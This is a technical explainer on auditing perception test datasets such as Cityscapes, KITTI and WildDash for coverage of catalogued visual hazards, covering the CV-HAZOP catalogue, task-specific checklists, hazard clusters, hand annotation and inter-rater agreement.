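# Auditing perception test datasets for coverage of catalogued visual hazards

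## What a hazard coverage audit checks

Developers test camera-based systems, such as the software a self-driving car uses to recognise roads and pedestrians, largely on fixed collections of images. A hazard coverage audit examines the collection rather than the software. The auditor searches the images for each item in a catalogue of things that can make an image hard to interpret, such as glare, fog or a dirty windscreen, and records which ones are missing.

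Cityscapes is a widely used test for models that label every pixel of a street image as road, car, person and so on. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and autumn. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they believed that such weather needs its own techniques and datasets. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists daytime and good or medium weather, but has no entry for the height of the sun. A car driving west on a clear evening has the sun in its lens, and a good Cityscapes score doesn't show whether a model can cope with that. Some of the images may well contain a low sun, but the labels don't record lighting, and the score is an average over the whole test set.

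Light affects performance even within this fair-weather set. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on 500 of their images and tested it on different parts of the test set. City size and region changed its score by less than 1.5 percentage points, but it scored 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year than on the test set as a whole. The researchers suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the cause, and checked by using outside temperature as a stand-in for cloud. The network scored 4.5 points better on cold days and 0.9 points worse on warm days. Temperature is a crude proxy, and tags for the light itself would have tested this more directly.

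Sun glare lowers the contrast between an object and its background, which object detection depends on, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). LISA, an established traffic sign dataset, contains no sun glare, so testing on its images cannot reveal how well a detector handles it. In *GLARE* (2022), which presents a dataset of traffic signs recorded in sun glare, standard detectors trained on LISA performed drastically worse on these images, while training on glare images improved performance significantly.

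### Benchmark and validation

Cityscapes is still a useful benchmark, a fixed set of images and a fixed scoring method that research groups use to rank their systems. Validation looks for the conditions under which a system fails, to judge whether it is fit for its intended use. It differs from verification, which checks that a program follows its specification. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), a thesis that collects four papers, treats benchmarking and validation as separate jobs that need different data. Ordinary images can be enough to rank systems, but most of them add little to validation, because the hundredth dry, evenly lit street tests hardly anything that the first 99 did not.

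Nobody can test every possible image. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, in the magazine *ERCIM News*, put the number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, at about 10 to the power of 739,811. They propose selecting the right 100 kilometres to drive instead of driving a million. They would group images into classes that pose the same difficulty, such as all images with glare, and test a representative of each class.

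That moves the problem to the list of classes. Researchers who want difficult images often pick a few conditions themselves. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) uses Cityscapes with artificial motion blur, low light and occlusion, each at three strengths. *LiDSeg* (2026), on segmentation in bad weather, uses Cityscapes images with synthetic fog and a second dataset, ACDC, with real fog, night, rain and snow. Neither paper includes low sun. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, mentions a sun-glare dataset called GLARE, but it is built for finding traffic signs and cannot score a model that labels every pixel. The choices in the two 2026 papers are reasonable for their purposes, but they don't show which hazards are missing. To find those, an auditor needs a list drawn up without any particular dataset in mind.

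### Hazards, test cases and coverage

The items on such a list are visual hazards, which are anything in the scene, the air, the optics or the sensor that can lower the output quality of a vision system. The word is milder here than in most safety engineering, where a hazard can injure someone. A visual hazard mostly reduces image quality, and people are harmed only if a machine acts on the wrong result.

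A test case is an input, usually one image or a pair of images, together with the output that the system should produce for it. That correct output is the ground truth. It is expensive: for the 5,000 finely labelled Cityscapes images, annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image on average. This is one reason to choose test images with care instead of simply adding more. (For a negative test case, an image outside the system's specification, the right response is to report failure.)

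Hazard coverage is the share of checklist entries for which a dataset has at least one usable image. If a checklist has 200 entries and the auditor finds usable images for 60 of them, coverage is 30%. Coverage measures the variety of hazards in a dataset, so adding ten thousand images of clear streets would not change it.

### The tasks and the usual score

Published audits cover a handful of vision tasks. Stereo vision estimates distance using two cameras side by side. The software finds the pixels in the two images that show the same point of the scene, then triangulates the distance from the shift between them. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to one class from a fixed list, so a row of parked cars becomes a single patch of "car". Instance segmentation outlines each of those cars separately. Panoptic segmentation does both, giving every pixel a class and each countable object,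 such as a car or a person, its own identity. What counts as a hazard depends on the task. A blank wall is a serious problem for stereo vision because there is nothing on it to match, but it may be no problem for a model that only has to label it "building".

For semantic segmentation the usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, say "person", it compares the pixels that the model labels as person with the pixels that really show one:

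IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels the model correctly labels as person, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly labels as person, and FN (false negatives) is the number of person pixels it misses. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, of which Cityscapes has 19.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 90 show road and 10 show a person. The model labels all the road pixels correctly but labels five of the person pixels as road. The IoU for "person" is 5 / (5 + 0 + 5), or 50%, and the IoU for "road" is 90 / (90 + 5 + 0), or about 95%. The mIoU is therefore about 72%, although 95 of the 100 pixels are correct. Averaging over classes gives each class equal weight, so good results on the large, easy class don't hide errors on the small one.

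The mIoU does not protect a rare condition in the same way, because Cordts and colleagues add up the pixel counts over the whole test set before they divide. Imagine 500 images like the one above, five of them with a low sun. The model is perfect on the other 495 and misses every person pixel in those five. The IoU for "person" is then 4,950 / 5,000, or 99%, the IoU for "road" is 99.9%, and the mIoU is 99.4%. The failure in low sun lowers the score by only about half a point. Anyone who reads only the total will think the model is excellent, and would have to score the five images separately to find the failure.

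### The CV-HAZOP catalogue

Most of this work relies on CV-HAZOP, a public catalogue of visual hazards from the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology. Zendel and three co-authors first presented it in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). HAZOP stands for hazard and operability analysis, a method that originated in the chemical industry. Experts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to help them identify what could go wrong. The AIT group applied the method to a generic vision system, following the light and then the data through seven locations: light sources, the medium (usually air), the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings,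 and after a year the experts had 947 meaningful entries, each with its own identifier.

Entry 481 is an example. The location is a single object, the parameter is its reflectance and the guide word is "as well as". The experts read this combination as an object with both a shiny and a dull surface. The consequence is a diffuse reflection with a highlight or glare, and the risk is that the glare distorts recognition of the object. Entry 482 starts from the same partly shiny object and adds local overexposure. A later paper, reprinted in Zendel's thesis, rewords 482 for stereo vision as a large glare spot that hides the same area in the left and right images, which a person can look for. The catalogue also includes the low sun from the opening example. Entries 45 to 48 describe a light source in front of the camera, with overexposed parts of the image, reflections from the optics and blooming,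 which is the spread of very bright light into neighbouring pixels.

Sources disagree about the catalogue's size, though probably only on the surface. Zendel's thesis gives 1,470 entries, and so does *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), a paper on reliability requirements for machine vision. It would be natural to conclude that the list has grown by half since the count of 947. But an annotated copy of the whole catalogue, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, has rows numbered from 0 to 1,469, and some of them contain only the word "MISSING" or a reference to another row. The 2017 journal paper that counts 947 meaningful entries also already cites an entry with the number 1350. So 1,470 is most likely the number of rows, and 947 the number that the experts found meaningful. (The 2022 paper works with 954 entries, a separate selection that leaves out those unrelated to images.)

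Zendel and colleagues made the catalogue free to use, invited outside contributions and promised to maintain it. It was last confirmed online on 22 November 2022, when Zendel consulted it for the thesis. Whether anyone still updates it is unconfirmed, so an auditor should keep a dated copy and cite entries by number.

### Datasets that recur

The stereo datasets Middlebury and KITTI appear often. Middlebury has indoor scenes, mostly still lifes under controlled conditions, while KITTI has road scenes recorded from a car, with ground truth from a laser scanner. Segmentation datasets include Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, a street-scene dataset from 2017 with a finer set of classes than Cityscapes. WildDash, which Zendel and co-authors published in 2018, contains driving scenes from all over the world, selected for their visual hazards. WildDash 2 followed in 2022 with over twenty times as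 many test cases, support for panoptic segmentation, and labels compatible with Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas.

### The order of work

The auditor first states the task and the surroundings in which the system has to work, then reduces the catalogue to a checklist of the entries that apply. For the street model, the auditor keeps a low sun in front of the camera but removes a fault in the program's timing, since no image could show it. People or trained classifiers then go through the images and note which hazards each one contains. The auditor uses these notes to calculate the coverage score and list the gaps.

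If low sun is missing from the dataset, its catalogue entry serves as a rough specification for new test images, which someone has to find or record and then annotate with ground truth. The last step is to test whether the hazards affect performance, for example by comparing the system's results on images with and without a low sun. Until then, each hazard is only an expert's prediction, and a dataset could score high on coverage even if its images are easy for the system to process correctly.

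## Turning a hazard catalogue into a checklist for one task

CV-HAZOP's entries are too generic for an auditor to use directly when searching a dataset. For example, "object is less complex than expected" doesn't specify what to look for in a photograph. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel et al. (2017) saw this as a shortcoming of the original method, because analysts can interpret the same entry very differently when applying it to a real task. Two people could then search the same images and report different gaps. The remedy is to write a separate checklist for each task, with one agreed wording for every entry.

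### The procedure

The auditor first writes down the system's intent, meaning its task, and its domain, meaning the conditions in which it has to work. A 2017 journal paper, reprinted in Zendel's thesis, gives an example for stereo vision. The intent is to match every pixel between the two images. The two cameras are fixed and expose at exactly the same moment, and the software uses only greyscale and ignores earlier images. The domain is indoor rooms and roads, including roads in snow, fog and rain. From this description, the auditor can remove entries about a camera that fires late, for example, but keeps every entry about fog.

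The auditor then goes through the catalogue and strikes the entries that cannot apply. The journal paper's guideline is to check whether each entry's meaning and consequence make sense for the task, whether its example fits, and whether the hazard would be visible in the test data. The reason for each deletion is worth recording, because a hazard struck by mistake will never show up as a gap.

The remaining entries need rewriting. Zendel recommends that experts and users of the specific application do this together, as in the original hazard analysis. They agree on a single summary that describes as precisely as possible what a test image must show. The table gives some entries from the stereo checklist, slightly shortened.

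| Entry | Meaning in the catalogue | Wording for stereo vision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no light source | Very dark image that contains little except sensor noise |
| 6 | Mirrors create apparent extra light sources | A light source and its reflection lie on the same epipolar line |
| 183 | The medium is optically thicker than expected | Fog or haze reduces visibility with distance |
| 376 | The object is less complex than expected | A simple object without texture or shading, such as a grey sphere |
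| 790 | The cameras are very close together | The left and right images are the same although the scene is varied |
| 904 | The camera moves too fast | Parts of the image show clear motion blur |

Entry 6 shows how much the task can add. For any point in the left image, the matching point in the right image must lie on one known line, called the epipolar line, and stereo software searches only there. It can therefore confuse a candle with its reflection only if both lie on the same line, as when a large mirror stands directly behind the candle. More than 20 entries in the stereo checklist mention epipolar lines or geometry, and an auditor of a street segmentation dataset would have to rewrite or delete all of them.

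Rewriting can also change the hazard itself. Entry 63 in the catalogue is a light source that moves faster than expected. In the stereo checklist, it has become a long, thin light source, such as a neon tube, that creates an unusual overexposed area. This is easy to recognise in a single image but no longer involves movement. Reporting only "entry 63 found" would therefore be ambiguous, so the auditor should publish the new wording along with the number.

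Next, the auditor merges duplicates. Entries 444 and 445 both start from an object without texture and differ only in the consequence the experts wrote down, so an annotator would tick both for the same blank wall. The stereo checklist drops 445 and keeps 444, reworded as large parts of the image being completely textureless.

The last step is to try out the checklist. Zendel et al. found that a checklist needs another revision after analysts first use it, to clear up misunderstandings, reduce annotation bias and remove further duplicates. Later audits of similar tasks can start from the revised list instead of the whole catalogue.

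After these steps, three stereo entries remain for a low sun in front of the camera. Entry 45 requires a visible light source with considerable overexposed areas around it. Entry 46 requires a light source, such as the sun, and the blurred spots of light it causes in the lens. Entry 47 requires streaks radiating from the source. Entry 48 is not on the list, but another entry covers blooming around the edges of a bright window.

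### Two checklists for stereo vision

The AIT group twice turned the catalogue into a checklist for stereo vision, with very different results. For the journal paper, six experts, some of them new to the catalogue, sorted its 947 meaningful entries. They judged 552 not applicable and 289 relevant. They could not judge the other 106 from the existing images without more background knowledge. They reworded only about a fifth of the relevant entries and considered the rest specific enough.

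For *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, published at the CVPR conference in the same year, Zendel et al. started with about 750 entries after removing most of those about time. They quickly discarded many that had nothing to do with stereo vision, which left 350 to discuss and rewrite. Some of those seemed too extreme for the domain, and many were duplicates. The final checklist has 117 entries.

The two tasks and their domains are nearly the same, so they can explain little of the difference. The second group's list was longer before merging, with 350 entries against 289, but the group then cut its list by two thirds. The journal paper describes no such merging, and its examples suggest that many of its 289 entries overlap. For example, it names six entries for forms of underexposure that the experts found in the datasets. Only three of them (21, 651 and 1123) are still in the list of 117.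 The second group probably removed the other three as duplicates, since a dark image looks much the same whether the lamp was weak or the aperture too small.

The shorter list is better for annotation because its entries are closer to things a person can tell apart in an image. The longer list is closer to a list of causes, so it may still be useful to an engineer who wants to know why an image is dark.

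Both numbers depend on a judgement about what counts as "too extreme", and the list of 117 still includes a camera between two parallel mirrors. The list also covers the catalogue's locations unevenly. Of its entries, 19 concern light sources, 10 the medium, 25 single objects, 29 several objects together, 25 the camera's optics and mechanics, and 9 its electronics. None comes from the seventh location, the algorithm.

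Merging entries in the list can change the coverage percentages calculated from it. For example, a list might have ten entries, six of which are causes of overexposure and four of which are unrelated hazards. Dataset A has images for all six causes of overexposure and nothing else, so it covers 60% of the list. Dataset B has images for only the four other hazards, so it covers 40%. If the auditor merges the six causes into one entry, the list has five entries. A then covers one of them (20%) and B covers four (80%), so the ranking reverses even though the images are the same.

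Undecided entries also affect the coverage percentage. If an auditor finds 100 hazards, that is 35% of the 289 relevant entries in the journal paper, but only 25% if the 106 undecided ones count as not found. It seems fairest to report undecided entries separately, because not knowing whether a hazard applies is different from knowing that it doesn't. Two percentages are comparable only if they come from the same checklist.

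### The ten clusters behind WildDash

For street scenes, the AIT group also combined the entries into groups. In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues started from the Cityscapes task definition and specified a forward view from a vehicle, with the camera placed roughly where a driver or passenger would look out, either behind the windscreen or outside the car. They also adapted the labels to streets outside Europe, because annotators would have had to guess if the definition had been written only for German streets. For example, a motorised rickshaw counts as a motorcycle unless its main purpose is to carry goods.

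Since the system has to work from a single image, the researchers removed most time-dependent entries. They reviewed the rest and rewrote those that fitted the task, but they don't report how many there were. They then grouped the entries into ten hazard clusters.

| Cluster | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus, compression artefacts |
| Coverage | Material on the road and other changes to its appearance |
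| Distortion | Lens distortion, for example from a wide-angle lens |
| Hood | The bonnet of the car that carries the camera |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden by other objects or cut off by the image border |
| Overexposure | Areas that are too bright, glare, halos |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain or snow that reduces visibility |
| Underexposure | Areas that are too dark, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a class, such as an uncommon vehicle |
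| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections of the car's interior |

In this table, "coverage" means what covers the road, so a dataset can have high hazard coverage without a single image in the coverage cluster. The WildDash 2 paper avoids this confusion in its main list by calling the cluster "road-coverage". It also shortens "windscreen" to "screen", but otherwise keeps the same ten clusters.

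Zendel and colleagues give two reasons for the grouping. Real driving footage doesn't always contain enough examples of each hazard to test it separately, and it is often impossible to tell the cause from the image. Blur, for example, can come from movement or a badly focused camera.

The clusters don't match the everyday names for hazards, which can cause trouble for anyone who starts with a list such as "glare, occlusion, reflection, weather, sensor faults". Glare belongs to the overexposure cluster, along with halos and images that are simply too bright. The three stereo entries for a low sun would all go there too, but an auditor who sees that the cluster is full still doesn't know whether any image has the sun in it. Occlusion has its own cluster, but an image in which the car's own bonnet hides part of the scene belongs under "hood".

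No cluster is dedicated to reflections. The car's interior reflected in the glass goes under the windscreen cluster. A wet road that reflects buildings fits best under the coverage cluster, because the road's appearance has changed. A pedestrian reflected in a shop window doesn't clearly fit any cluster, even though a segmentation model could easily label the reflection as a person. In the stereo checklist, 16 of the 117 entries have reflectance as their parameter.

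Weather is spread over at least three clusters. Falling snow counts as particles, snow on the road as coverage, and drops on the glass as windscreen. According to the WildDash 2 paper in Zendel's thesis, still images of rain often show no drops in the air, or show the rain only as water on the windscreen, so the particles cluster has fewer images than one might expect. An auditor can't tell from that cluster alone whether a dataset includes rainy days.

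Fog and snow have the opposite problem. They look quite different but share the particles cluster. Fog fades the scene gradually with distance, while snowflakes put small, sharp spots in front of it. The stereo checklist has separate entries for haze, for flakes or drops that resemble real objects, for particles with motion blur, and for a single particle close to the camera. The WildDash researchers planned to split their cluster after it gave mixed results, but WildDash 2 still groups fog, rain and snow together.

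Camera faults are the largest gap. Poor focus falls under blur, and lens distortion has its own cluster, but sensor noise has none. The 2018 benchmark includes images of pure sensor noise and of interference from digital and analogue transmission, but treats them as negative test cases. That makes sense for an image that is only noise, but it leaves no place for a moderately noisy image on which the system should still work, such as one from an ageing sensor. Dirt on the camera lens also has no clear cluster. The task definition allows a camera outside the car, with no windscreen in front of it, and an annotator would probably assign mud on its lens to the windscreen cluster because no other fits better.

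### Detailed entries or clusters

A detailed entry is more useful for filling gaps because it specifies what to photograph. Entry 259 in the stereo checklist describes a scene in two roughly equal parts, one full of particles and the other free of them, and suggests a view in which a roof keeps the rain or snow off part of the scene. A photographer could take that picture on the next wet day, but if asked only for "more particles", might return with more images of the same foggy road.

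Clusters are better for measuring performance. The first WildDash benchmark had 141 images on which a system was expected to give a normal result. If the segmentation checklist had been as long as the stereo one, there would have been little more than one image per entry. A bad result on a single image may just as well come from an unusual truck or a confusing junction as from the hazard. Zendel et al. acknowledge that a single test case per hazard on their detailed list can be informative, but that representative statistics need more.

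An auditor can use both detailed entries and clusters by assigning every entry to a cluster and tagging images with the entry. Adding up the entry tags then gives the count for each cluster. Cluster tags can't be converted into entries without looking at the images again, because "particles" could mean fog or snow. Detailed tags take longer to make, so a reasonable compromise for a large dataset is to tag every image by cluster and record detailed entries only for the rarer hazards. Low sun would be a good candidate, because it is easy to miss within the overexposure cluster.

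### Other lists to start from

An auditor can also start from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, instead of CV-HAZOP. The standard deals with dangers that arise without any component failing, and it calls the circumstances that set them off triggering conditions. The WildDash 2 paper refers to the standard's 2019 version, which used the term "triggering events", and gives overexposure and weather effects as examples. Triggering conditions overlap largely with visual hazards, but they must be able to set off dangerous behaviour by the vehicle, whereas a visual hazard only has to make a vision system's output worse. An auditor who starts from triggering conditions therefore needs to know what the vehicle does with the output. The resulting list may be closer to real accidents, but it would be harder to reuse for another vehicle.

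The Japanese automobile manufacturers' list of perception disturbances is another candidate, as are lists of camera failure modes. Lists of failure modes typically come from failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each component of a system can fail and what would follow. The AIT group considered this method for its own catalogue but chose HAZOP because it works for systems about which little is known at the start and its guide words help people come up with ideas. A list of failure modes should cover noisy sensors and damaged lenses well, which the WildDash clusters do not. It would be a poor source for the rest of the checklist, because hazards such as driving into a low sun don't involve a camera failure.

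The same procedure works for any of these lists. The auditor has to strike the entries that don't apply, describe what an image would show for each of the rest, and merge the duplicates. When combining lists, it helps to keep each source's numbering next to the new wording. Otherwise "lens flare" from one list and "light source in front of the camera" from another can easily end up as two entries for the same photograph.

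## Marking hazards in images by hand

Once the checklist is ready, someone has to look through the images and record which hazards they contain. For a street dataset, this could mean noting once that the dataset includes a low sun, or outlining the glare in every image and grading how bad it is. The second approach allows more analysis later but takes much more work.

### How much to mark

One example of each hazard is enough to calculate coverage. In the journal study on stereo vision reprinted in Zendel's thesis, the experts divided the relevant entries among themselves and marked each hazard at least once in every dataset where they found it. They considered marking every occurrence too much work for a proof of concept. They marked 236 areas in two Middlebury datasets and KITTI, which together contain 243 image pairs.

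These marks show that KITTI has reflections on the windscreen, but not in how many images. The unmarked images also can't serve as a comparison group without the hazard, since some may still contain it. An auditor who later wants to compare a model's results with and without low sun has to check every image for it.

The experts outlined each affected area by hand, and software calculated a box from the outline. After comparing error rates for outlines and boxes, they concluded that boxes are often good enough. WildDash has only tags for the whole image. These work well for fog, which affects most of the view, but a tag doesn't show where a glare spot is or whether a pedestrian is behind it. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel and co-authors recommend adding labels within the image, because otherwise the unaffected surroundings outweigh a small hazard in the score.

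For WildDash, Zendel and colleagues also graded the severity of each of the ten clusters in every image as none, low or high. "High" means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or the appearance of people or vehicles, and "low" covers all other occurrences. They graded about 1,800 candidate frames, which took some 18,000 grades, before choosing the final images.

The scale mixes the strength of a hazard with its importance. A small patch of glare on an empty road is "low", but if a cyclist rides into it, the grade becomes "high" although the light hasn't changed. That makes sense for a driving benchmark, but an engineer measuring how much glare a model tolerates would need a different scale, such as the share of overexposed pixels. The rule also doesn't define "large parts" with a number, so two careful people can grade the same image differently.

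### What counts as a find

The rules in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* are stricter, because the aim was to find one good test image per entry. The analysts first looked over each dataset for recurring themes and difficult situations, such as visible light sources, mirror-like reflections and large occlusions. They then searched for an image to match each entry. The image had to meet every restriction in the entry's wording, and the affected part had to have valid ground truth and be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image.

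In a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, 1/64 of the area is a patch 256 pixels wide and 128 high. Through a lens that takes in 50 degrees, the sun's disc is only about 20 pixels across and covers roughly a hundredth of that patch. Whether sun glare meets the size rule therefore depends on the overexposed area around the sun, and annotators need to agree on where that area ends. A glare spot that hides a distant pedestrian can be too small for the size rule but still count as "high" in WildDash, so for street images it seems sensible to accept a hazard that meets either condition.

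If several images fit an entry, Zendel and co-authors prefer one with no other hazard, because a failure on it is easier to explain. Otherwise they take the image with the strongest effect and the largest affected area. Because they prefer single hazards, the test set will contain few combinations, even ones drivers often meet, such as a low sun lighting up the smears on a dirty windscreen.

At least two people examined each dataset, and the group dropped finds that the experts disagreed on, that were too small, or that had no ground truth. This is the cautious choice for an audit, because wrongly accepting an image of low sun hides a gap in coverage, while wrongly dropping one may waste someone's time looking for a replacement.

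The results should still have a separate line for hazards found only in images the rules excluded. The paper counts 48 of the 117 checklist entries as found and 50 as missing from every dataset. The other 19 probably belong in this separate category. Better ground truth alone may fill some of those gaps, which could be cheaper than recording new scenes.

In the journal study, the annotation tool showed the images in random order to reduce bias from their sequence. Otherwise, annotators who need only one example of each hazard would probably take most of their examples from the beginning of the dataset.

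### Ambiguous causes and wording

If the checklist has separate entries for motion blur and poor focus, an annotator who can't tell them apart has to guess or tick both. Ticking both makes coverage look better than it is, because the audit then counts two hazards where only one effect is visible. The eight overexposure entries that the experts found in the journal study may overlap in this way, and their underexposure entries probably do.

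The auditor can list all entries that share an image and count them as one unless other evidence distinguishes them. Video sometimes provides that evidence. Motion blur should disappear when the car stops at a traffic light, whereas blur from a badly focused camera remains.

Differences in how people read an entry are harder to detect. For example, entry 706 describes a reflecting object that is closer to the camera than expected. One annotator may accept any nearby shop window, while another requires a mirror image that a system could mistake for the real scene. If only one of them handles the entry, the audit records a find or a gap without showing that the other would have decided differently. The journal study had this weakness because the experts divided the entries among themselves. But each expert searched all three datasets for the same entries, so comparisons between datasets should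 be fairly consistent.

Vague severity grades cause similar trouble on a larger scale. WoodScape, a driving dataset with labels for dirt on the camera lens, divides each image into clear, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque areas. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber checked the 5,000 public images by hand for *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) and found 685 with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent classes, for instance when the same scene was "transparent" in one image and "semi-transparent" in another. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the images.

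The original definition separated the two middle classes by whether a person could recognise an object through the blur. Beránek and colleagues replaced this with visible signs. In a transparent area, lines and structures stay intact even if colours change, as with a little dust. In a semi-transparent area, lines bend or colours become unrecognisable, but objects remain distinguishable. Similar definitions would also help with the WildDash grades.

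The researchers then had a single expert clean the training data, to avoid disagreements between experts. This makes the labels more consistent, but it is unknown whether a second expert would have agreed with them. Models trained on the moderately cleaned data did about as well as those trained on all of it. This is weak evidence about the value of cleaning, because the test set kept its original labels. A model that had learned the better definitions could be marked wrong for applying them.

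### When the hazard damages the ground truth

An image that clearly shows a hazard can still be useless as a test case if the hazard also disturbed the ground truth. Reflections, transparent objects, occlusions and very dark materials cause problems for both stereo cameras and the laser scanner used for KITTI's ground truth. According to the journal study in Zendel's thesis, ground truth covers 45.7% of the pixels in KITTI overall but only 37.0% of those inside the outlined hazards. In both Middlebury datasets, it covers more than 91% of the hazard areas.

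The hazards explain only part of the difference in KITTI. When the researchers placed areas of the same size at random in the images that contained hazards, the figure was 42.0%. About five percentage points of the drop therefore come from the position of the hazards, and some of it comes from which images the experts had marked or from measuring small areas.

Missing ground truth can make a hazard look harmless in an audit. Suppose a street scene contains a shiny black car on which the stereo software fails completely. If the laser got no signal back from the car either, those pixels have no ground truth, and the score excludes them. The auditor marks the hazard as covered, and the software scores well despite failing on the car. Overlaying the ground truth on the image before marking the hazard as covered would reveal the gap in the ground truth.

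People who label images by hand face the same difficulty as the model, since they see the same dark or cluttered image. *Disentangle then Parse* (2023) reports missing and wrong labels in NightCity, a dataset of 4,297 labelled images for segmenting streets at night, and corrects 2,554 of the label maps (59%). In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers checked the boxes around objects in 97 KITTI images. They removed 41 of the 566 boxes and added 430, nearly all for cars that were heavily hidden, far away or cut off by the image border.

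Missing boxes distort the result in the opposite direction from missing laser points. If a half-hidden car has no box, a detector that correctly finds it is scored as raising a false alarm, so occlusion appears to cause detector errors that are really labelling errors. An auditor who finds an unusually large effect for a hazard should inspect the supposed errors before attributing them to the model.

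### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to find unclear entries is to have two people mark the same images independently and compare the results. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who answer "none" for almost every image will agree most of the time even if they guess. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each grade. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

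In this invented example, Anna and Ben grade overexposure in 100 street images.

| | Ben: none | Ben: low | Ben: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: none | 70 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Anna: low | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Anna: high | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 76 | 15 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 6 + 6 = 82 images, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.82. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.76 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.09, or about 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.55, which is below the usual threshold despite the 82% agreement.

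When "low" and "high" are combined into "present", Anna and Ben agree on 89 images, expected agreement is 0.63, and kappa rises to 0.70. They can tell fairly reliably whether an image is overexposed but not how badly. Anna marked ten images "high" and Ben marked nine, but only six images are in both sets. An auditor could use their marks to check coverage, but shouldn't yet use them to compare a model's results on "low" and "high" images.

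When a hazard is rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. If Anna and Ben each see a low sun in two of the 100 images, but only one image is the same, they still agree on 98 images, and kappa is 0.49. The low value is useful because it reflects disagreement about the few images the auditor cares about. With so few cases, it's better to discuss each one than to rely on kappa.

Measured agreement between raters depends heavily on the question. Two people who rated driving images for *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.93 on whether there was a stop sign, 0.69 on traffic density, and only 0.33 on visibility at intersections. Grading hazards is more like judging visibility than checking for a stop sign, so low agreement on a first attempt would not be surprising.

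More annotators can settle some disputes. For *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three people labelled each of 503,875 images for 12 weather attributes, including the intensity of the weather and water on the windscreen. The researchers used the majority label, and if all three people disagreed, they set the attribute to "unknown" or excluded it. This probably removes borderline cases more often than clear ones, so the remaining images may make weather look easier to recognise than it is on the road.

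Annotators also need a label for images they can't classify. In *Near real-time map building with multi-class image set labelling* (2020), researchers sorted road images into dry, wet and snowy, and created a separate class called "poor" for 1,108 images that people couldn't classify, largely because of darkness. Such images are worth rechecking in a hazard audit, since one too dark for a person to judge may be a good example of underexposure.

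On a long job, annotators may also drift from the agreed definitions. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), on shadows in overhead images, describes a check that would suit hazard outlines. Every batch of 100 images comes with five extra test images whose correct outlines are already fixed, and annotators can't tell which ones they are. If the average overlap with the correct outlines is at least 0.90, the batch passes to a spot check by a senior annotator. If it is below 0.80, the annotator has to redo the failed images. If it is between the two, the annotator gets written feedback and five more test images in the next batch.

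### Condition tags that datasets already have

Many datasets come with tags for weather or time of day, which could save an auditor much of this work. BDD100K, a driving dataset made from 100,000 videos, tags each image with its weather, type of scene and time of day, but the tags do not grade severity (*BDD100K*, 2018). The dataset also records whether each labelled object is partly hidden or cut off, which is useful for the occlusion cluster. The table shows the weather tags of the daytime and night images in the training set, as counted by Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*.

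| Weather tag | Daytime | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 22,884 |
| Partly cloudy | 4,262 | 49 |
| Overcast | 7,551 | 72 |
| Rainy | 2,522 | 2,208 |
| Snowy | 2,862 | 2,249 |
| Foggy | 48 | 67 |
| Undefined | 7,029 | 442 |

About a fifth of the daytime images have the tag "overcast", but only 72 of nearly 28,000 night images do. The sky can't be that much clearer at night, so annotators probably couldn't see the clouds in the dark and chose "clear". Across all times of day, the weather is undefined in 8,119 of the 69,863 training images, and any of these could contain a hazard that a search by tag would miss.

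*Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2025) compares BDD100K's tags with its own definitions and reports that overcast and night scenes are often tagged "undefined". The count of 7,029 daytime images with that tag is consistent with the claim about overcast scenes, but the 442 at night hardly support the claim about night scenes. The paper also finds that BDD100K uses "snowy" when there is snow on the ground, while the paper reserves the word for falling snow. An auditor who assigns all snowy images to the particles cluster could therefore report thousands of examples of snowfall, many of them taken under a clear sky. Those clear-sky images belong in the cluster for changes to the road's appearance.

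With a single weather tag, annotators also have to choose one condition when two occur together. Rivera and colleagues describe a rainy scene with snow in view and water drops on the lens, and another in a tunnel, where the weather outside can't be determined. Their dataset has a yes-or-no tag for brightness that impairs vision, which is closer to the low-sun hazard than anything in BDD100K. They acknowledge that "too bright" is subjective, and their annotators answered "no" for some very bright images because important details were still visible.

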